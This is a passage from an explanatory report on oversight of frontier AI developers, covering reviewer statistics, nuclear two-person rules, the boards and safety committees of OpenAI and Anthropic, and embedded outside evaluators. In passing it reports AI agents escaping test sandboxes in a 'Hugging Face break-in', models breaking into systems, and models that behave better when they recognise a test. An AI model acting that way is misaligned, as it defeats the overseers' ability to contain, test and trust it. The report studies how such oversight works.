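Later versions of the theorem allow for such common causes. Once the evidence is fixed, the voters' remaining errors may be independent. But each voter must then also be more likely right than wrong given that particular evidence, which is implausible when the evidence is misleading. The encyclopedia concludes that larger groups can become more reliable, but not infallible.

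Suppose a developer's briefing is sound 90 per cent of the time. Reviewers are right 70 per cent of the time when the briefing is sound and 30 per cent of the time when it is misleading. A single reviewer is then right in 66 per cent of cases. The majority of a very large committee is right almost every time the briefing is sound and wrong almost every time it is misleading, so it is right in almost 90 per cent of cases. Adding members cannot raise the figure above 90 per cent, but improving the briefing can.

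Condorcet's theorem also requires the question to have a correct answer, as does the question of whether a model can write working malware. How much risk a country should accept in return for better medicine is partly a question of values, so formulas that assume reviewers share the same goals do not settle it.

Shared errors weaken unanimity in particular. If the three reviewers all share one judgement, with the usual error rates, in 30 per cent of cases and judge independently in the other 70 per cent, unanimity passes 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 6.6 per cent of unsafe releases, compared with 0.8 per cent if they always judge independently. A thousand reviewers who all shared one judgement in 30 per cent of cases would still pass 6 per cent of unsafe releases, and they would block nearly every safe release in the remaining cases.

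A unanimous vote is also weaker evidence that a release is safe. Among the releases that all three approve, there is now one unsafe release for about every 226 safe ones, instead of one for every 1,731. A board that didn't know its reviewers shared a blind spot would overestimate the ratio of safe to unsafe releases by a factor of more than seven.

### When extra safeguards make things worse

The simplest formulas hold each reviewer's error rate constant regardless of the number of reviewers. But *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), a longer treatment of Sah and Stiglitz's model, already recognised that an organisation's structure affects the errors individuals make within it.

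After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. He identified three ways it might happen:

- **Shared failure:** an added guard may cause the whole system to fail, for example by helping the attackers.
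- **Shirking:** guards may leave the work to their colleagues, like the students in Darley and Latané's experiment.
- **Overcompensation:** people who feel better protected may take bigger risks.

Guards have turned on the people they protected. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes how Indian officials kept Sikh bodyguards in Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's security unit after her violent crackdown on Sikh separatists in 1984. Two of the bodyguards killed her that October. Physical safeguards can also cause the harm they are meant to limit. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* describes a partial meltdown at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, which happened because liners installed to limit meltdown damage blocked the flow of coolant.

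Access to model weights is a parallel case in AI. Releasing a model might require three approvals, but one person with access and bad intentions is enough to steal it. Each additional evaluator who can copy the weights therefore makes theft easier, even though the review becomes stricter. Letting evaluators test the model without being able to copy it avoids most of this problem.

Shirking can also cancel the benefit of adding reviewers. If a release needs unanimous approval, three independent reviewers who each miss 20 per cent of unsafe releases together miss only 0.8 per cent. If each becomes so lax that they miss 60 per cent, together they miss 21.6 per cent, which is more than one careful reviewer would miss alone.

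Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that Sagan had no data on the size of effects such as shirking. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each new guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. If any one effective guard can stop an attack, two guards together are 84 per cent effective, four are 76 per cent effective and six are useless. Bunn changes only one assumption: each new guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level. The team's effectiveness then peaks at about 92 per cent and declines gradually as more guards are added. If each new guard lowers individual effectiveness by 5 per cent instead, the team soon approaches 100 per cent.

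Bunn added that having more guards can improve performance. Guards who feel hopelessly outnumbered may run away, and a very small team may be unable to keep two people at every critical post. But he also knew of reports that US plants were overworking guards and hiring in a hurry, which would make each guard less effective. He recommended using mock attacks to measure the effect of team size.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) used a simulation to test Sagan's three mechanisms and found support for two. Shared failure could make the system less secure, and shirking made it less efficient and worsened the shared failure. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire. Because the simulation started from Sagan's hypotheses, it tests their consistency more than it tests whether real guards behave this way.

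### Two-person rules for nuclear weapons

Armed forces have used approval rules for irreversible acts for decades. The US two-person rule requires at least two people for many tasks involving nuclear weapons, so that nobody can tamper with a weapon alone. *Two-man rule*, from The President and the Bomb, explains that in missile silos two keys have to be turned at nearly the same time and are too far apart for one person to reach both. US safety rules also require each person to know enough to recognise a wrong procedure. Bunn reports that guards of Russian nuclear weapons follow a three-person rule.

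These rules guard against unauthorised acts, and the officers do not have to judge whether a valid order is wise. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making* finds that in practically every nuclear-armed state, a single head of state holds the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Under a similar arrangement at an AI company, it would take two engineers to publish a model's weights, but the chief executive alone would decide whether to publish them.

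Even a strict procedure can weaken over time. On 29 and 30 August 2007, a US bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear missiles that its crew believed were unarmed. Nobody noticed for 36 hours, according to the Center for Public Integrity. *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts that four groups were supposed to check the missiles before take-off but did not follow the procedures. Staff at the base had once marked nuclear missiles with orange cones and several placards, but by 2007 they used a single sheet of paper.

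If four groups each independently missed an error 20 per cent of the time, all four would miss it once in 625 times. But the groups at Minot had let their standards slip together. The US Air Force's investigation blamed a breakdown in training, discipline, supervision and leadership, all of which affect every group on a base at once. Three and a half years later, a Pentagon advisory board recommended fewer inspections of nuclear units, according to Kristensen's *Defense Science Board*.

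### The Soviet submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships were pursuing the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo. In the usual account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire it but needed the consent of the other two senior officers, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) tells this version but notes that the details are controversial.

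The evidence for a formal vote is thin. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group that collects declassified documents, the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedoes if an American attack holed their submarines. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* says the three officers had agreed among themselves to vote, but that the historian Serhii Plokhy does not confirm that a vote took place. Peace News still treats it as established that all three had to consent.

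The witnesses also describe different moments. Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team, recalled that the captain, Savitsky, was furious and threatened to "blast them now" while the submarine was under water. In Orlov's account, which Mozgovoi (2002) published in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*, Savitsky then calmed down, consulted the other two officers and decided to surface, but Orlov does not mention a veto.

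In other accounts, the greatest danger came after the submarine had surfaced. An American aircraft flew low overhead with searchlights and gunfire, and Savitsky thought war had begun. He ordered an emergency dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. In a 2012 account by Ryurik Ketov, captain of another submarine, Savitsky could not get down quickly because a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called Savitsky back. The National Security Archive (2022) notes that neither Ketov nor the other surviving officers who told the story had witnessed this exchange. When Arkhipov spoke in 1997, he did not mention his own part in it.

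If Ketov is right, Arkhipov helped because he had different evidence. Below deck, all three officers had endured the same extreme heat and explosions and had heard no news for two days, so a vote there would have had far less value than three independent judgements. On the tower, Arkhipov could see a signal that Savitsky, the captain, had missed. He was senior enough to be heard, and a blocked stairway gave him time to speak. None of that depended on a unanimity rule. But this is only one case, and the rule, if there was one, may still have made Savitsky more willing to listen.

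### Designing an approval rule

Giving reviewers different evidence matters more than adding reviewers. If the three reviewers in the example shared a judgement in 10 per cent of cases instead of 30, unanimity would pass 2.7 per cent of unsafe releases instead of 6.6. One reviewer could read the raw logs while another ran new tests and a third interviewed the staff. Each should record a verdict before they pool what they know, because discussion can reveal a missing fact but can also make people conform.

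A supervisor can check how independent the reviewers are by giving them 200 releases with planted faults. If each reviewer misses 20 per cent and their errors are independent, all three should miss the same fault only once or twice, compared with about 13 times if they share a judgement in 30 per cent of cases. This test can't find blind spots that its designers share with the reviewers, so someone from outside should choose some of the faults.

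Paying reviewers from different sources matters for the same reason, since auditors paid by developers may all go easy on a client they want to keep. More than one person should also hold the power to appoint and dismiss reviewers. To discourage shirking, each reviewer should have a named task and answer for it personally, even when others are checking the same release.

The rule should be stricter for acts that nobody can reverse. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, so a majority may be enough to approve its launch. The developer can't take back the weights once it publishes them, so publication should need something closer to four approvals out of five.

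A single reviewer should be able to order a short pause, because it is easy to reverse. With three reviewers, this rule would delay 27.1 per cent of safe releases. But suppose that a two-week pause does only a twentieth as much harm as blocking a safe release outright, and is long enough to reveal the danger. Letting any one reviewer order the pause is then better than requiring two if an unsafe release does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. If the reviewers were deciding whether to block the release outright, that threshold would be 48 times. Extending the pause should require more votes, because a long delay can let a rival move ahead permanently.

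## Checks inside the company: boards, trusts and safety committees

A chief executive who wants to release a disputed model answers first to the company's board of directors. An approval rule works only if the reviewers hear about the danger and other people respect their decision. A board can be left unaware of the danger, and its decision can be ignored.

### What a board can and cannot do

In most companies, shareholders elect the directors, who approve the largest deals and can hire and dismiss the chief executive. Directors leave daily business to managers and may meet only a few times a year. They have the legal power to stop almost anything the company does, but they can stop only what they know about, and most of what they know comes from the managers they are supposed to check.

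Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Anthropic describes this duty in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

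This legal form lets directors turn down money. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports an example from Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley. Even if Twitter's directors had thought in 2022 that Elon Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a public benefit corporation would have had grounds to refuse.

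But the form does not oblige them to refuse, because the law leaves the balance to their judgement. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue over how directors struck the balance. Those suing must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. A member of the public harmed by a model can't sue the directors on this ground. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes if the public benefit becomes costly.

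### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to attract investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

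On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, learned of the dismissal just before the public did. Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The talks failed, and on Sunday night the board appointed its second interim chief executive in three days.

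Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new laboratory. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it lost because the company's value lay in people who could leave, and Microsoft was offering those people jobs and computers. Many of them were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and a collapse would have ended that sale. If the staff had gone, the directors would have controlled a charity with almost nobody to pursue its mission. A fuller explanation might have won some employees over, but the directors gave them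 no reason to accept losing their leader and their money.

People still dispute what happened inside the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than worry about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. The crisis is therefore weak evidence about how a board would fare if it dismissed someone over a specific danger. It does show that dismissal is a clumsy way to control a company. Delaying one model for a month harms staff and investors far less, so they have less reason to revolt.

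### OpenAI's safety committee

In May 2024, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee made up of directors. The committee can delay a major release until the company has resolved the committee's concerns, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments.

In October 2025 OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation holds 26 per cent of the equity, but its control comes from a special class of shares. These give the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors, and the power to remove them.

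The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have objected to the change. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI promised in return for California's consent:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore investors' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation and has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
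- The committee can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors receive.
- The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a weakening of its power to appoint directors.

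The mission-only duty is stricter than ordinary public benefit law, under which directors may trade some safety for profit. The agreement also sends disputes to a San Francisco court, so both shareholders and a public official can enforce it. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, quotes testimony from the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, in a lawsuit between Musk and Altman. Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He reported no pushback. Few supervisors of AI can point to real delays like these. But nobody has published when or why the committee acted, so outsiders can't tell whether it held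 back a dangerous model or only needed more time for paperwork.

Suppose an evaluator at OpenAI finds, ten days before a launch, that the new model can take over a company's network unaided. The head of product thinks the safeguards are good enough. The evaluator's team reports to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that assesses the risk and recommends safeguards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. The foundation's board gave the committee its authority and could presumably take it away, but would have to notify the attorney general first.

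All this assumes that the committee learns of the dispute. Caputo (2024) pointed out in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that the chief executive appointed the advisory group's members after consulting the board, and that nothing protected them from dismissal. If the evaluators saw a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The directors thus relied on the chief executive's appointees for the evidence they needed to challenge him.

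Warnings can fail to reach a safety committee even when everyone involved is honest. If a serious warning has to go through three people between the evaluator and the committee, and each passes it on 80 per cent of the time, it arrives in 0.8³, or 51 per cent, of cases. Even a committee that never made a mistake would then miss almost half the dangers. If evaluators could also write to the committee directly, and did so half the time when the usual route failed, the committee would hear of 76 per cent.

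The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 happened during tests, before there was a release to approve. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew that agents had already escaped their sandboxes, or whether it had any say in restarting the tests. OpenAI has assigned the committee to oversee the investigation. The committee's mandate covers model development as well as deployment, which suggests that the restart fell within it. However, OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", the words that define the committee's right of approval.

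The committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them supervise the company. If they lack staff, they can get help from the company, because the agreement requires it to provide the people and services the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. The foundation's board makes the final decision on what is reasonable.

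That board has a conflict of its own and adds little protection beyond the company's board, because the two have nearly the same members. Until September 2026, every foundation director except Kolter sat on both. Two directors on both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. The Delaware Attorney General gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not sit on the company's board (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, became the second such director in September, and he attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with seats on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

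OpenAI's written rules also differ in legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken this law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and Fortune (2026) reported that penalties could reach millions of dollars. In May OpenAI published a separate plan to comply with SB 53 and European rules. The campaign Not For Private Gain considers this plan a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework because it leaves out, among other things, the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities. If the campaign is right, California can't fine OpenAI for breaking its strongest promise to stop development.

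### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic lets people with no financial stake in the company choose most of its directors. They are the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats. The trust elects four of the company's seven directors, although one of those four seats needs an additional approval. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors with the right incentives for decisions whose consequences reach far beyond Anthropic.

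According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Four trustees were in place when Anthropic went public: Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic's founders helped to select the first trustees, so their judgement of people still shapes the trust.

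The flotation of November 2026 added a second centre of control. Anthropic now has five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
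| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders hold a majority in the general vote, which elects the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, so public investors can't elect anyone against the founders' wishes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders keep this majority however many new shares Anthropic issues, and even if they give away nearly all their own. If most of the founders can't agree, the F share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of the A shares. The F share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

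A trust entitled to appoint most of a company's board can lose its majority when a seat falls vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) works out who held each seat in October 2026, before the flotation. One of the trust's four directors had resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him. That left three directors from the trust and three others, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so the trust's directors could not outvote the other three.

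Shareholders may also be able to override the trust. Its designers wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a large enough supermajority could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. They called this a "failsafe" and said the required majority would rise over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could use it to overrule or abolish the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found a threshold of 85 per cent of the general vote in an earlier charter, but it was unclear whether that was the override the designers meant. The charter that loops read in October contained no such override, which suggests that any override is in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

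If the override counts general votes, the founders' new share leaves everyone else with 49.9 per cent, so no supermajority is possible without the founders. Amazon, Google and the public could not abolish the trust against the founders' will. This makes the trust safer from investors but more dependent on the founders, who include the executives it is meant to check.

Money still gives outsiders influence. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic's stock and Google owns 13.4 per cent, though neither has general voting rights. But Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. Zinner found no sign that a supplier had used these contract rights to press the company. Suppliers would have little need to, because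 directors considering a long delay to a model already know what the company owes.

If the evaluator with the dangerous model worked at Anthropic, the warning would go to executives, who decide with their staff how to deploy models. It is less clear than at OpenAI who could then stop the release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, says the IPO filing shows who can pause a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that such a decision go to the board. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, says the filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

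The most plausible reading is that the board can stop a release, because it can overrule and dismiss executives, while the trustees can only replace directors who fail to do so, which may take longer than ten days. The trustees receive advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and could use the time to press the directors they chose. Anthropic's trustees are more independent than OpenAI's committee, which has close ties to its company's board, but the committee has an explicit power to stop a release and the trustees do not.

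### Google and Meta

The founders of Google and Meta keep control through shares that carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about three-fifths of Meta's. Neither Alphabet nor Meta is a public benefit corporation.

At Google, the evaluator's warning would rise through Google DeepMind to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The board could overrule him, and Page and Brin could replace the board. They don't run the company day to day, so they could in principle side with the evaluator against its management. Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman as well as its controlling shareholder. His directors could object to a release, but they hold their seats only as long as he wants them to. (Meta's Oversight Board rules on posts, not on models.)

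Such arrangements are common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in America in 2025 had more than one class of share. Founders who can't lose a vote are free to decide whether to give up a quarter's profits for safety.

### How much an inside check is worth

A company's directors can meet the same afternoon a problem arises, while a legislature may need years to respond. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) consider laws necessary but expect companies to have moved on to the next generation of technology by the time legislators respond to the last one. Insiders can also examine unreleased models and trade secrets that a company would hesitate to show anyone else. OpenAI's directors, unlike outside critics, now also have a legal duty to put the company's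 mission first on safety questions.

Amodei told the crowd at the IPO that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start. Critics quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) expect the stock market to test that commitment. Sharma suggests that investors check whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. Neither company has publicly faced that test, and outsiders might not know if one did. As Aprill told Stokel-Walker, companies aren't "required to make very much public", so it is hard to judge how well they are governed.

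Yoshino and Lemos, who sit on Meta's Oversight Board, complain that Anthropic's trust works in "near-total opacity". They want overseers to have funding that the company can't withdraw, serve fixed, staggered terms that end early only for good cause, and publish their decisions with reasons. Caputo wants similar protection for the internal teams that test models. The board would have to ratify their appointment, and a separate fund would pay them even if the company stopped growing. His model is the Federal Reserve, which funds itself with interest from its own securities and whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms. Bernanke, who once led the Fed under those protections, has a one-year term as an Anthropic trustee, although his fellow trustees, not the company, decide whether to renew it.

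Caputo concedes that independent safety teams would add friction and use resources that could otherwise go into useful products. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for a team that supplies the board's evidence, since directors with the power to stop a release can't use it on a danger they never hear about. But the main fact of November 2023 was that almost the whole staff could leave for a rival employer over a weekend, and no internal protections would have changed that. Caputo thinks some outside regulation would still be necessary.

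### A named person on every decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies keep a record of major decisions, so that warnings are harder to lose. Before acting on a decision, a company would write down who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the action. Afterwards it would add what happened. They insist that the record name a person, because it tends to become unclear who is responsible when a committee decides.

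An outside supervisor would read the whole record. The public would see a summary that included who made the decision and whether anyone had objected. The supervisor would keep objectors' names confidential, so that a junior employee could object without being punished for it. If someone overrode a warning, that person's name would be public. The company could keep sensitive content secret if it stated why and for how long, but it could not hide that the record exists.

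The proposal covers much more than releases. By the time a chief executive approves a launch, staff have already decided which tests to run, which training environments to filter and which incidents to class as minor. Under the proposal, for example, a named senior person would have had to record the alert, any objection and the reason for going on before OpenAI's staff let the test behind the Hugging Face break-in continue on 27 June. Whoever considered the later restart could then have read that record.

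Objections need to be logged before the decision, because one logged afterwards could not have changed it. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want the objector's pay and promotion to be independent of the outcome. If a decision leads to serious harm, a public review would examine whether the person in charge had disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing. It would not punish reasonable decisions that turned out badly. Otherwise executives might avoid risky decisions, like a surgeon who refuses the sickest patients to keep his death rate low.

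AI agents would need an entry too, because an agent can keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. In one 2026 survey, 82 per cent of organisations found unapproved agents running. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the figure as rough.

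They argue that surgeons, pilots and judges sign for their decisions without slowing down. This is too optimistic for a company where, by their own estimate, one release may involve hundreds of decisions. Recording 300 decisions at half an hour each would take 150 hours, which is easily manageable for a frontier developer. The greater risk is that a senior person who signs 300 entries stops reading them, as the crews at Minot stopped checking their missiles. Company lawyers may also advise staff to write as little as possible, since a plaintiff could use the record in court. Staff are more likely to write honest entries if courts and regulators treat a well-documented mistake more leniently than an undocumented one.

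A company can start keeping such records before any outside supervisor exists. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee would be the obvious first reader. If its members could open the records themselves, they would not have to rely on the person who overrode a warning to tell them about it.

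## Outside evaluators and auditors: access, pay and the right to publish

Directors who get their evidence from the chief executive's staff need a second source, and outside evaluators can be one. OpenAI has let other organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4 in 2023. Before GPT-5 came out, these organisations tested how well it could plan laboratory work, attack computer systems and get around human oversight. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic went further and let evaluators work inside their companies.

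### Testing a model and auditing a company

A test of a model can be small and quick. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. METR could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities this way. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not run research projects lasting several weeks by itself, but it based this judgment partly on earlier trends and a little extra evidence from Anthropic.

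An audit of a company examines its conduct, including whether safety monitors cover every place where staff use a model, who reads the alerts, and whether managers keep their published promises. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, much of the risk depends on the procedures around the model, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. The Hugging Face break-in fits the first two reasons, since it happened during internal tests and the way staff handled the warnings made it worse.

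Company records also hold far more evidence than a test can produce. A fault that appears once in 1,000 runs has about a 10 per cent chance of turning up in 100 test runs, but would turn up about 1,000 times in a million transcripts of internal use.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives another reason to supervise companies instead of models. Developers update their models almost weekly, so a rule written for one model is soon out of date, while the company stays the same.

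### From scope to follow-up

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's own safety claims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo is checking at OpenAI. One is that models have not tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use, which a single transcript of an attempt would refute. The drawback of this approach is that a developer can leave its most awkward subject out of the list of claims.

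Evaluators then need access to models, records and employees. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in 2025, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Interviews matter because outsiders don't know which documents to ask for. Employees "tell you what you're missing", said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

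Collecting records for an outsider can uncover problems before the outsider reads anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found the fourth break-in by its models. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed only while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed these and found no other case as serious. Because Claude was checking the work of other Claude models, it could have missed cases due to a blind spot they share.

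Before publication, the company reads a draft and marks what it wants removed. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a model release is due, so evaluators can check whether earlier problems persist.

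Letting a company veto a whole report is more harmful than letting it redact parts. Suppose evaluators find a serious problem in 30 of 100 reviews and companies veto 20 of those 30. Readers see 80 reviews, 10 of which report a serious problem, so they will think the rate is 12.5% when it is 30%.

### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements for four evaluators. In an accord with the White House, both companies had promised to work with outside assessors.

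| Evaluator and host | What the evaluators examine | What the company can keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks across the company, including how far AI speeds up its research | Non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Confidential information, and anything learned only from staff unless OpenAI confirms it |
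| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar faults | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Confidential information |

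Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI's evaluators also publish independently, but OpenAI can ask them to delay publication. It is not allowed to ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable.

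Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the fullest terms. Transluce, a research nonprofit, takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies the devices. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee.

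The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a large gap. If Transluce found an internal model behaving like the unreleased one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its pilot does not offer this. Von Arx told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about a manager might well keep quiet. OpenAI responds that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

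Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. By early December, Apollo was complaining that the access was too narrow for a credible assessment. OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", its head of research said, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

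Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

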